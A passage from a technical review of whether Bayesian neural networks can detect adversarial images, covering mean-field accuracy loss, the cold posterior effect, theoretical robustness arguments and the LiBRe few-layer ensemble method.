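The 2021 complaint no longer applies to training time, at least for someone using IVON with a suitable architecture, but it still applies to prediction. Shen and colleagues averaged predictions over 64 weight samples to get their best results, and wrote that the extra computation sampling requires is difficult to fix.

Ordinary classification can easily avoid this problem by using only the mean of each weight. A ResNet-50 trained with IVON classifies 77.30% of ImageNet images correctly this way, compared with 77.46% when it uses 64 samples. Most users would accept a loss of 0.16 percentage points to save 63 passes. A detector that relies on disagreement does not have this option, because it must compare predictions from more than one setting of the weights.

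Detection may also need more samples than classification. Klein and colleagues found that expected entropy stabilized after a few samples, while mutual information needed many more, especially on unfamiliar images. They considered 30 samples close to the minimum for a reliable estimate.

None of the recent methods was published with evidence that it detects attacks. Osawa and colleagues mentioned adversarial experiments only as possible future work. The later groups tested calibration, random corruptions such as blur, or images from other datasets, such as photographs of house numbers. Unlike adversarial inputs, these images are not chosen to fool a particular network. IVON also learns an independent Gaussian for each weight, as did the mean-field ResNet-50 that performed far worse than guessing against FGSM in tests by Deng's group. A better optimiser may find a better distribution of this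 kind, but reducing the compute needed for training is not in itself a reason to expect the detector to work.

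## Why Bayesian networks lose accuracy on clean inputs

Most inputs to a working classifier are clean, so few owners would install a detector that makes the classifier less accurate on them. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no publicised industrial use of a BNN as of early 2020. Researchers still disagree about why BNNs often predict less well than ordinary networks.

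### A penalty for every weight

One likely cause is the KL term in the ELBO, which penalises the approximate posterior for moving away from the prior. For a mean-field Gaussian, this term is a sum over the weights. If the prior has mean zero and spread s, a weight with mean μ and spread σ adds

log(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − ½

This is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A weight that keeps the prior's mean and spread adds nothing. A weight with mean zero and 23% of the prior's spread adds about one nat.

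Suppose that each of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights adds one nat to the KL penalty in the ELBO. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so the penalty is 20 nats per image, and even a network that predicted every training label with certainty would have an ELBO of −20 nats per image. A network that guessed uniformly among the 1,000 classes and kept its weights near the prior would have an ELBO of about −log 1,000, or −6.9 nats per image, so training would favour the network that guesses. For a network with a perfect fit to have the higher ELBO, its weights would have to add less than 0.35 nats each on average.

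In practice, training avoids most of the penalty by leaving many weights close to the prior. These weights are nearly random, so the units they feed produce noise that the next layer has to suppress. For a unit with 1,000 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, leaving the incoming weights at the prior adds nothing to the penalty. Setting the outgoing weights' means to zero and their standard deviations to a hundredth of the prior's adds about 4.1 nats per weight, or 41 in total. If using the unit instead added one nat per weight, the total would be 1,010. The ELBO is therefore higher with the unit switched off unless using it improves the fit by more than the difference. A network that loses many units this way has less capacity than its size suggests and underfits, predicting even its training labels poorly.

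The arithmetic does not prove that large mean-field networks must fail. The Bayes by Backprop network that Rawat's group used for MNIST had about 2.4 million weights for 60,000 training images. At one nat per weight, its penalty would have been 40 nats per image, twice the figure for ImageNet, but the network still classified clean digits well. Digits are easy enough that a network can do without most of its weights, while it needs a much larger share of them to sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

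Theory also suggests that very wide Bayesian networks can lose accuracy. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) shows that the predictions of certain mean-field networks approach those of the prior as the layers get wider, and includes experiments with a single layer of 4,096,000 units.

Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, attributes more of the accuracy loss to optimisation. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from its mean. With 25.6 million weights of equal standard deviation σ, a typical sample is about 5,060σ from the mean, and samples this distant make the training gradients noisy. Farquhar argues that independent Gaussians suit deep networks well, because several simple random layers together can produce complicated distributions over predictions.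 Farquhar also proposes a modified Gaussian whose samples stay closer to the mean. If Farquhar is right, better training could recover much of the lost accuracy without a richer posterior.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel's group avoided variational inference and its KL penalty altogether. They sampled weights with Langevin dynamics and varied the temperature τ of the posterior:

p_τ(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/τ)

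At temperature τ = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. At τ = 0.1, every training example counts ten times, and the prior is raised to the tenth power. The group used the term "cold posterior effect" for the improvement in predictions at temperatures below 1.

The experiments used a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a network with convolutional and recurrent layers that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The ResNet-20 was sampled over 1,500 epochs to get an ensemble of 27 sets of weights. At a temperature of τ = 1, both networks did worse than the same networks with ordinary training, which reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved clearly once τ fell below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 the ensemble beat the ordinary network. For film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

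The finding was embarrassing because τ = 1 is the only temperature that follows from Bayes' theorem. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had used cold posteriors, sometimes by accident. In one, a programming mistake set the temperature to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published BNN that performed well at τ = 1.

"How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" reports several checks for faulty sampling. On small networks with artificial data, its sampler closely matched HMC, and both worked best at τ = 1. On the real tasks, changing the batch size did not remove the advantage of sampling at τ < 1. Even an infinitely large ensemble at τ = 1 was estimated to do worse than the ensembles sampled at lower temperatures. These checks make a simple sampling error unlikely, but the sampler may still not have found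 the true posterior of a ResNet-20.

### Competing explanations

Wenzel's group suspected that the prior was at fault. When they drew weights for the ResNet-20 from its standard Gaussian prior, each resulting network put most of its probability on the same few classes for nearly every image, which is an implausible assumption to make about photographs before seeing any data. But changing the width of the Gaussian did not remove the effect.

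Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found better evidence against the prior. The prior enters the posterior once, however many training images there are, so it matters more when there are few. They trained on random subsets of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with between 4,096 and 32,768 images. They found no cold posterior effect with the full dataset, but they did find one with the subsets, and it was strongest with the smallest.

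Data augmentation is the best-supported explanation for the original CIFAR-10 result, because the effect disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code without it. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out why. Suppose that training picks one of K cropped or flipped versions of an image at random each time. On average, the sampler then behaves as if the image contributed

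p(y | version 1)^(1/K) × ... × p(y | version K)^(1/K)

Each augmented version of an image has a weight of only 1/K, which is equivalent to a temperature of K for the augmented dataset. Setting τ = 1/K restores full weight, but this overcorrects because ten crops of one photograph are not independent examples. Augmentation also cannot fully explain the effect, which appeared on Noci's subsets without it.

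Laurence Aitchison proposed that the cold posterior effect comes from curation, which means keeping only images with clear labels. If S people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps only those on which they all agree, the probability of a label is p(y | x)^S instead of p(y | x). Five labellers would then justify a temperature of about 1/5. Noci and colleagues tested this with neural networks as the labellers and found the effect only when they curated the test images as well as the training images. CIFAR-10 and the full SVHN dataset are curated, but neither showed the effect without data augmentation. Curation therefore looks like a possible cause, but a minor one in practice.

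Kapoor's group made a more general argument, that the usual classification model overstates label noise. Suppose that every possible set of class probabilities for a training image is equally plausible at first. After seeing one label, the expected probability of that label among C classes is 2/(C + 1). With 100 classes, this is only 2%, even if the label is certainly correct. Counting the label 1/τ times changes the figure to

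(1 + 1/τ) / (C + 1/τ)

which is 50.5% at τ = 0.01. A real network's prior does not make all class probabilities equally plausible, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. The group then changed the model to expect confident predictions on training images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and data augmentation, the standard model worked best at τ = 0.001, while the new one did about equally well at every temperature and needed no cooling.

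The explanations are compatible because each describes a way of giving the training labels too little influence. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of this claim, showing that a cold posterior effect implies that the ordinary posterior underfits. The effect also occurs outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures improved Bayesian networks that learned to play simple video games, a task with no curated labels.

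### The approximation as a cause

Two 2026 studies shifted attention to the approximate posterior. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) found a cold posterior effect in linear regression with the correct prior, the correct noise level and no augmentation. They proved that mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty about the weights, which is the usual complaint about it, but that its predictions are on average too uncertain on inputs like the training data.

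A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose that all P inputs to a linear model always have the same value, so the data determine only the sum of its P weights. Let each weight have a prior variance of 1, and let the data reduce the variance of a prediction from 1 to 0.01 for a familiar input of length 1. An unfamiliar input, for which the values cancel out, keeps its variance of 1. A mean-field posterior must spread the information about the sum evenly over the separate weights:

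| Number of weights | Exact variance, familiar input | Exact variance, unfamiliar input | Mean-field variance, either input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.912 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field model's variance on familiar inputs is almost as high as it was before training. Setting the temperature τ to 0.011 would correct this, because every variance in this model is multiplied by τ, but it would also make the variance on unfamiliar inputs far too low. A detector would perform poorly at any temperature because familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same variance.

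The proof covers only linear regression, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two small networks on points from a sine curve. The network with 512 units per layer was much less certain near the training points than the one with 16.

In a broader experiment, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, combined seven approximation methods with four priors and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures similar to MNIST, without augmentation. The results depended heavily on the method and little on the prior. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, the two mean-field methods, showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and had the weakest results overall even at their best temperatures. Methods that train a group of interacting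 networks depended less on temperature and often matched or beat ordinary training.

This does not rule out the prior as a cause in general, because Cheng and colleagues tried only simple priors with fixed settings. For detectors, however, the approximation now seems the more important cause. Nearly exact HMC did well at τ = 1 without augmentation, but it takes too much compute to run on a large network, and the approximations people use instead lose accuracy.

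### What the remedies give up

The most common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a number λ below 1:

E_q[log p(D | w)] − λ × KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

In the ImageNet example, λ = 0.1 cuts the penalty from 20 nats per image to 2, well below the loss from guessing. Wenzel and colleagues list papers with values from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and show that using λ is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 1/λ while leaving the prior alone. With λ = 0.1, the network learns as if ImageNet contained 12.8 million independent images. The result is still a proper posterior, but for data that nobody collected, so its uncertainty is too small if the original model was right. Kapoor's group reply that the original model was wrong about label noise, so a λ below 1 can represent the data more faithfully. That defence works for clean labels, but it is weaker when someone picks λ only for the best validation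 accuracy.

Wenger and colleagues drop the KL term, which in effect sets λ to zero. The prior then serves only as the starting point of training. The result is no longer an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, and they do not present it as one.

Another remedy is to train an ordinary network first and use its weights as the starting means, as Izmailov's group did for their mean-field baseline. Variational training then doesn't have to find a good solution through noisy gradients, but the resulting distribution describes only the neighbourhood of the one solution that ordinary training found. The objective is also unchanged, so if the ELBO is higher for a network that underfits, long enough training can still undo the good start. Centring the prior on the trained weights would prevent that, but if those weights came from the same images, the data would be counted twice.

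Deep ensembles avoid this loss of accuracy because each member is an ordinary network with ordinary accuracy, and averaging their predictions usually improves on it. Their Bayesian justification is looser because they weight every member equally, whereas a posterior would weight each region of solutions by its total probability. Some of the methods that Cheng's group tested partly correct this by adding a force that pushes the networks' weights or predictions apart, so that the group approximates a posterior. These methods still need several complete networks, which requires the extra training computation that variational methods were meant to avoid.

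### How large the loss is

The published gaps between Bayesian and ordinary networks range from several percentage points in one direction to several in the other:

| Study | Bayesian method and network | Data | Bayesian accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osawa and colleagues | Bayes by Backprop, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 67.7% | −3.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Variational network in BATer | 143 ImageNet classes | 61.5% | 65.1% | −3.6 |
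| Osawa and colleagues | VOGN, ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 67.4% | 67.8% | −0.4 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Mean-field from trained weights, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 86.5% | 83.4% | +3.0 |
| Shen and colleagues | IVON, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.5% | 76.6% | +0.9 |

A loss of three percentage points is serious for a classifier in use. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it would mean 1,500 more mistakes, even before the detector rejected any images. The IVON result shows that a mean-field network of this size need not lose any accuracy, so the complaint by Deng's group about predictive performance no longer holds for every BNN.

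It is less clear how reliably others can reproduce that success. Cheng's group found that IVON performed worse than ordinary training on much easier datasets, but they tried only two starting learning rates for it and trained without augmentation, so their result may reflect default settings more than the method's limits. They advise choosing the approximation method first and then tuning the temperature on validation data. This advice is sensible for a classifier but incomplete for a detector, because validation images resemble the training data, and Odgers's group found that the temperature that best matched the exact posterior on such data was consistently too low for unfamiliar inputs.

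## Whether a better posterior would detect adversarial inputs

The detectors described so far use crude approximations to the posterior, which may be why they fail. If that is the only reason, better inference would eventually solve the problem. Gal and Smith concluded in 2018 that inference was the main obstacle. Researchers have since tested parts of this claim on problems small enough for a nearly exact posterior.

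### Two conditions and a proof

Gal and Smith's theorem requires the network to have every symmetry of the data built in and its epistemic uncertainty to rise fast enough away from the training data. They count an altered input as adversarial only if the network is confident about it. An image that gets the wrong label with a probability of 55% does not count, so the theorem is about detection.

For two classes, call a prediction confident if it gives one class a probability above 90%. The proof then has four steps:

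1. Add to the training set every transformed copy that the symmetries allow, such as shifted versions of a digit. By assumption, the network labels all of these points correctly with probability 1.
2. The network's output changes continuously, so each point has a small ball around it in which the network stays confident of the same label.
3. Outside all the balls, by assumption, mutual information exceeds the entropy of a 90/10 prediction, which is 0.325 nats.
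4. Predictive entropy is never below mutual information, so it also exceeds 0.325 outside the balls, and no prediction there is confident.

Every input is therefore either inside a ball, with the label of a training point, or outside, with an unconfident prediction.

The third step assumes most of what a detector needs. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that such a network exists, and that some architectures might raise their uncertainty too slowly or not at all. The step also requires that, at the edge of a ball, the averaged prediction still give one label at least 90% probability while mutual information has already reached 0.325. That is possible only if all the uncertainty is epistemic, with nine in ten sampled networks completely certain of one label and the rest certain of the other. Real networks can only approximate this extreme.

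The symmetries matter because a network can avoid adversarial examples by rejecting nearly every input. On the concentric spheres, a BNN without rotational symmetry would be confident near its training points but uncertain about almost every other valid point, which would make it useless as a classifier.

### A nearly exact posterior on synthetic digits

To test the second condition, Gal and Smith built a training set of images with a known probability density. They trained an autoencoder that compressed MNIST digits to points on a plane, kept the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian on each point, and decoded 5,000 samples from this mixture. When they attacked an ordinary network, the density of the images fell as the images became adversarial. They then used HMC to sample the weights of a small convolutional network, and its mutual information was high where the density was low.

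They also attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method and compared the results with random noise of the same size:

| Network | Size of change | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
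| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The HMC network resisted the attack far better than the ordinary network, and it was uncertain about the attacked images where the ordinary network was confidently wrong. But it was almost as uncertain about images with harmless noise. At the larger size, average entropy was 0.59 after an attack and 0.53 after noise, so entropy would be little help to a detector that has to accept noisy images. Noise alone also changed many more of the HMC network's labels than the ordinary network's. The attack was not the strongest available, since it drew only one new set of weights for each gradient.

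On ordinary MNIST, dropout's uncertainty had holes, where the network was confident far from the training data. HMC's did not, so the dropout approximation caused them. Gal and Smith used the holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. It lays a grid over the map of digits, measures the network's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the confident points farthest from the training data into images. In a test with only 15 images, the network labelled 76% of the resulting nonsense images with over 90% probability, compared with 60% for a gradient attack.

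Pooling several dropout networks gave only partial protection. With changes of up to 0.1, the momentum attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 37% for one dropout network to 26% for four, but with changes of up to 0.175 the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, down from 91%. On photographs of cats and dogs, pooling five networks raised the AUROC of mutual information from 0.63 to 0.77. That test followed the set-up of Smith and Gal's other study, in which Feng and colleagues later found coding errors, so the result needs independent confirmation.

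### Better inference or a better prior

The concentric spheres allow a cleaner test because their labels contain no noise, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) used spheres in 500 dimensions and only 1,000 training points. Its model, a logistic regression on the squared coordinates with one weight per coordinate, is much simpler than a neural network, but it can represent the correct boundary. Slice sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, can also sample its posterior accurately.

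The ordinary version made no errors on 100,000 validation points, but an attack that could search anywhere on a sphere found points that this version misclassified with more than 99% confidence. The table shows the highest wrong-class probability the attack found for each method. The last column gives the probability at the same points when Bekasov and Murray drew a new set of 1,000 models.

| Method | Average probability of the correct class, validation points | Wrong-class probability, attacked models | Wrong-class probability, new models |
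|---|---|---|---|
| Single best setting | 1.000 | 0.999 | n/a |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | n/a |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational Gaussian | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Variational, more flexible | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC, prior with symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

Accurate sampling helped a great deal. Even at the worst point for MCMC, the prediction was close to 50/50, which a detector could flag, and most of the attack's success depended on the particular 1,000 models it had targeted. The attack on the bootstrap ensemble, which trains each model on a random resample of the data, carried over to a new ensemble because the members shared a weakness. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the posterior at its peak, and here the Gaussian was so wide that the model's predictions were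 uncertain for every input.

But a more accurate posterior did not reliably resist the attack better. The variational Gaussian missed the large weights typical of the true posterior and still came close to MCMC. A more flexible version fitted the posterior better but resisted the attack less well. The largest improvement on MCMC came from a new prior that allowed all the weights to be close to one shared value, as a spherical boundary requires. With this prior, the attack found no misclassified points, and confidence on ordinary points rose. Bekasov and Murray chose it because they already knew the boundary's symmetry, and nobody can write down such a simple symmetry for photographs.

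### A theorem about vanishing gradients

On a different argument, Bayesian averaging could leave an attacker with no direction to follow. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) considers a network with unlimited width and data. Such a network fits the data perfectly everywhere on the data manifold, so moving along the manifold does not change its loss. Any gradient must therefore point off the manifold, into regions where the data do not constrain the network.

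Suppose that all the data have z = 0, and that the posterior contains the functions x + 5z and x − 5z. Both fit the data equally well, and each is easy to attack by changing z. Their average is x, so changing z does not affect the averaged prediction. Carbone's group showed that every perfectly fitted network has a counterpart with the opposite gradient in directions off the data manifold. They argued that with a flat prior, the two networks get the same posterior weight, so these gradients cancel in the average.

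Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe that last step as a conjecture and prove it under different assumptions. They use the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian weights becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. A kernel K(x, x′) states how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. After training, the average prediction is

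m(x) = Σ a_i × K(x, x_i), over the training inputs x_i

where the numbers a_i do not depend on x. If the kernel depends only on the dot product x·x_i, so that K = g(x·x_i), then moving x in a direction v changes the prediction at the rate

Σ a_i × g′(x·x_i) × (v·x_i)

If the manifold is a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, every v·x_i is zero, so the sum is zero. This result holds for any amount of data, but it covers only the gradient perpendicular to the manifold. The gradient along the manifold disappears only if the network also fits well there.

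| Assumption | Situation in practice |
|---|---|
| Infinitely wide layers | Layers are finite, so the cancellation is partial |
| Almost no loss anywhere on the manifold | Even the ResNet-50 trained with IVON misclassifies more than a fifth of ImageNet's validation images |
| A flat manifold (a smooth one in the 2020 version) | A flat subspace contains every blend of two members, but a blend of two photographs rarely looks like a photograph |
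| Independent Gaussian priors (flat ones in the 2020 version) | Gaussian priors of this kind are common |
| An average over the true posterior | Large networks use approximations |
| An attack that follows the average gradient | Attackers can use other methods |

Bortolussi's group expect the result to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because many kernels give weight only to nearby training points. However, Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that no rigorous test shows how close a given network is to the limit. The theorem also describes the gradient only at points on the manifold. A typical neural network's kernel includes a term in x·x, and the part of that term's gradient that points off the manifold is zero only when x is on the manifold. An attack that begins with a small random step may therefore find a nonzero gradient to follow.

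In experiments on a simple regression problem, the cancellation was partial but clear. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient off the manifold was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 for ordinary training. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, PGD failed on 86% of images for HMC, 51% for a variational network and 33% for an ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, with changes of up to 0.05, the figures were 64%, 58% and 41%. HMC had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images in both datasets.

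In the 2020 paper, the HMC network was 97% accurate on MNIST under PGD, but only 85% accurate when every pixel was randomly changed by 0.1. This should have caused concern, because PGD had failed to find mistakes that clearly existed within the budget. Feng and colleagues later could not reproduce these experiments and successfully attacked HMC networks.

Even if the theorem held in practice, it would be about robustness, not detection. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the gradients cancel only on average and their variance generally does not vanish. In the example, the two functions differ by 10z, so their disagreement grows as an input leaves the manifold, which is what a detector needs. But the theorem puts no lower bound on that disagreement, and Bortolussi and colleagues note that well-designed attacks easily fool detectors that rely on uncertainty.

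### Samples from one solution or several

Common approximations may also miss most of the disagreement between models in a full posterior. Training from different random starting weights leads to different solutions, or modes, but dropout and Gaussian approximations usually cover only the area around one of them. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) measured how much this affects predictions.

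They started from a trained network and sampled others around it using dropout, independent Gaussians, correlated Gaussians and steps in random directions. For each sampled network, they measured the share of test images on which it disagreed with the original. They divided this share by the sampled network's error rate, because a poor network disagrees more simply by making more mistakes. For example, a network with 90% accuracy that disagrees on 6% of images scores 0.6.

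At a given accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than samples from any of the four methods did. The gap was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks, up to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so results from small networks may understate the problem. But the Gaussians came from the last stages of ordinary training, and a fully trained variational posterior might behave differently.

Later work suggests that the limit comes partly from search. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) built ensembles of five ResNet-20s that all stayed in one basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. They trained one network briefly, then continued training five copies of it, each with the images in a different order.

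| Data | Average single network | Five networks, one basin | Five networks, separate basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.9% |

On the two harder datasets, the single basin provided a little over half of the gain in accuracy. Lion and colleagues closed much of the remaining gap without leaving that basin by training the networks to imitate an ensemble from separate basins. A single basin therefore contains more variety than ordinary training finds, but they needed the ensemble from other basins to find it.

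Ensembles can also be made more Bayesian. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes anchored ensembling, which pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior so that the ensemble approximates a posterior. But covering more modes of the posterior helps a detector only if the modes disagree about adversarial inputs, and the success of transfer attacks suggests that they often agree.

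### Uncertainty that need not rise away from the data

A more basic objection is that even exact inference does not guarantee uncertainty far from the training data. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) considers a model that allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Enough data from any one region will determine which function is right, and the uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including far from the data. The functions in a posterior can differ on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior allows several answers for those inputs and the data leave more than one of them plausible.

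For a Gaussian process, a single noiseless observation at x₁ is enough to show the effect. The remaining variance at x is

K(x, x) − K(x, x₁)² / K(x₁, x₁)

One common choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, depends only on the distance between the inputs. It equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Exact Bayesian inference then gives a variance that is zero at x₁ and returns to 1 far away, which is ideal for detection. For single numbers, the kernel K(x, x′) = x × x′ describes straight lines through the origin. Exact inference with this kernel gives a variance of x² − x²x₁²/x₁², which is zero for every x because one point fixes the slope.

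Unlike the RBF kernel, the kernel of a wide ReLU network does not have constant prior variance, and Henning and colleagues found no clear link between the kernel and the distance between inputs. On a two-dimensional problem, the resulting uncertainty did not follow the data well. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar results, so a crude posterior approximation did not cause the problem.

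D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, extend the argument to the prior over the weights and the activation function. Two Gaussian priors of different widths fitted the same data well but gave very different uncertainty away from the data. A cosine activation function produced nearly the same behaviour as the RBF kernel, which makes it a possible remedy. However, they warn that this kernel's uncertainty probably stops tracking the density of the data for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

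They also argue that detection can conflict with generalisation. For data with a repeating pattern, a prior that encoded repetition gave a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. It also gave confident predictions far outside the training range, where the RBF kernel's predictions were uncertain. This makes Gal and Smith's two conditions harder to satisfy together. Built-in symmetries let a network make confident predictions about new images, but the designer has to ensure that this confidence extends only to valid ones.

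Most of this evidence comes from one- or two-dimensional problems, and none of it involves deliberate attacks. It shows that Bayesian inference does not guarantee good detection, but a particular BNN may still detect unfamiliar inputs well.

### Good results from small training sets

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, report a case where it does. An ordinary network trained on little data tends to overfit and become confident about everything, so a prior should help most when data is scarce. They trained mean-field networks on at most 5,000 images, drew 500 weight samples, and tested whether the networks could recognise images from four other datasets as out-of-distribution. The table gives the AUROC averaged over those four datasets. For MNIST they trained a LeNet-5 from scratch, and for CIFAR-10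 they used a ResNet-18 with a prior based on weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | BNN, predictive entropy | BNN, mutual information | Accuracy, ordinary and BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 | 84.2%, 92.6% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 88.3%, 95.2% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 | 97.0%, 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.687 | 86.1%, 88.0% |

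The advantage on MNIST is large and does not depend on an accurate posterior, since the networks used a mean-field approximation and Raina and Schmah cut the KL term to a tenth of its normal weight. The BNNs also classified digits more accurately, so some of the benefit may come from the prior preventing overfitting.

On CIFAR-10, entropy's detection score improved by less than one percentage point, and mutual information did far worse than the ordinary network's entropy. The best measure was the largest of the network's raw class outputs, averaged over the weight samples, which scored 0.926 compared with 0.907 for the same measure from an ordinary network. Averaging discards the disagreement between samples, so the improvement came from a better average prediction. Raina and Schmah attribute the failure of mutual information to the simple Gaussian prior, since mutual information did well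 on MNIST when the prior was a mixture of two Gaussians. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in architecture, data and pretraining.

### Random shifts and deliberate changes

Raina and Schmah tested images from other datasets, not images chosen to make the network confident. For such random shifts, average performance is the right measure, and better inference can improve it by removing regions of false confidence like those found with dropout. Even for these shifts, a better posterior does not always help, since HMC had poor accuracy on corrupted images.

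An attacker needs only one input that fools the classifier and gets past the detector. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the random changes that fool its classifier. Someone who tries 1,000 such changes independently has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses. Better inference might reduce the miss rate to 0.01%, but 100,000 attempts would give the attacker the same chance. An attack that follows gradients would need far fewer attempts.

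Even the exact posterior might fail to detect some adversarial inputs. If an attack exploits a regularity in the training data that people cannot see, networks sampled from that posterior might all give the same wrong answer, because the regularity is real evidence for that label. More training data of the same kind would make them agree more closely.

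## Making only the last layers Bayesian

A detector might not need an accurate posterior if its designers can train the disagreement into it. Deng and colleagues' Lightweight Bayesian Refinement (LiBRe) starts from an ordinary trained network, makes only its last block Bayesian, and trains that block's sampled versions to disagree about noisy images. In their main ImageNet tests, LiBRe kept the network's accuracy and detected almost every attack. It failed badly against attacks also designed to keep the uncertainty low.

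### Twenty versions of one block

LiBRe begins with a finished network, such as a ResNet-50 that someone has already trained on ImageNet. It keeps one copy of most layers and makes C = 20 copies of the last residual block, a small group of convolutional layers just before the output layer. The approximate posterior gives each copy equal probability:

q(w) = (1/C) × Σ_c δ(w_b − w_b,c) × δ(w_s − w_s,0)

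Here w_b are the weights of the last block, w_b,c are their values in copy c, and w_s are the weights all copies share. The symbol δ denotes a distribution with all its probability on one point. Sampling from this posterior means picking one of the 20 blocks at random.

Deng and colleagues call this distribution a few-layer deep ensemble. It differs from an ordinary deep ensemble in that the members share most of their layers and all start from the same trained weights, not from separate random ones. The KL term of the ELBO reduces to weight decay. If the shared weights have a decay coefficient of λ, each copy of the block has λ/C, because it carries only 1/C of the probability. (Strictly, the KL divergence between isolated points and a Gaussian prior is infinite, so the derivation treats each point as a very narrow Gaussian.)

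Training then has to make the copies differ. The simplest rule would pick one copy for each batch of images, but the shared layers would then have to adapt to a different last block at every step, which makes their gradients noisy. LiBRe picks a copy separately for each image:

L* = (1/|B|) × Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i; w_b,c(i), w_s)

B is the batch, |B| is the number of images in it, and c(i) is the randomly chosen copy for image i. With 20 copies and a batch of 200 images, each copy handles about ten. The shared layers get feedback from all the copies, while each copy learns from its own random selection of images and gradually diverges from the others.

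### The reward for disagreement

LiBRe measures disagreement by feature variance. Let z_t be the list of numbers that copy t of the block outputs for an image, and z̄ the average of these lists over T copies. The score is

U(x) = [Σ ‖z_t‖² − T × ‖z̄‖²] / (T − 1)

If two copies output (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squares of their outputs sum to 2, the squares of their average (0.5, 0.5) sum to 0.5, and U is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Unlike scores based on class probabilities, this formula works for tasks without a fixed list of classes, such as matching faces.

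The Bayesian part of the training objective gives the copies no particular reason to disagree about attacks. Deng and colleagues therefore added a second term. They change every pixel of a training image by a random amount between −ε_train and ε_train, run the noisy image through two different copies, and reward the distance between the outputs up to a limit γ:

R = (1/|B|) × Σ_i min(‖z̃_i,1 − z̃_i,2‖², γ)

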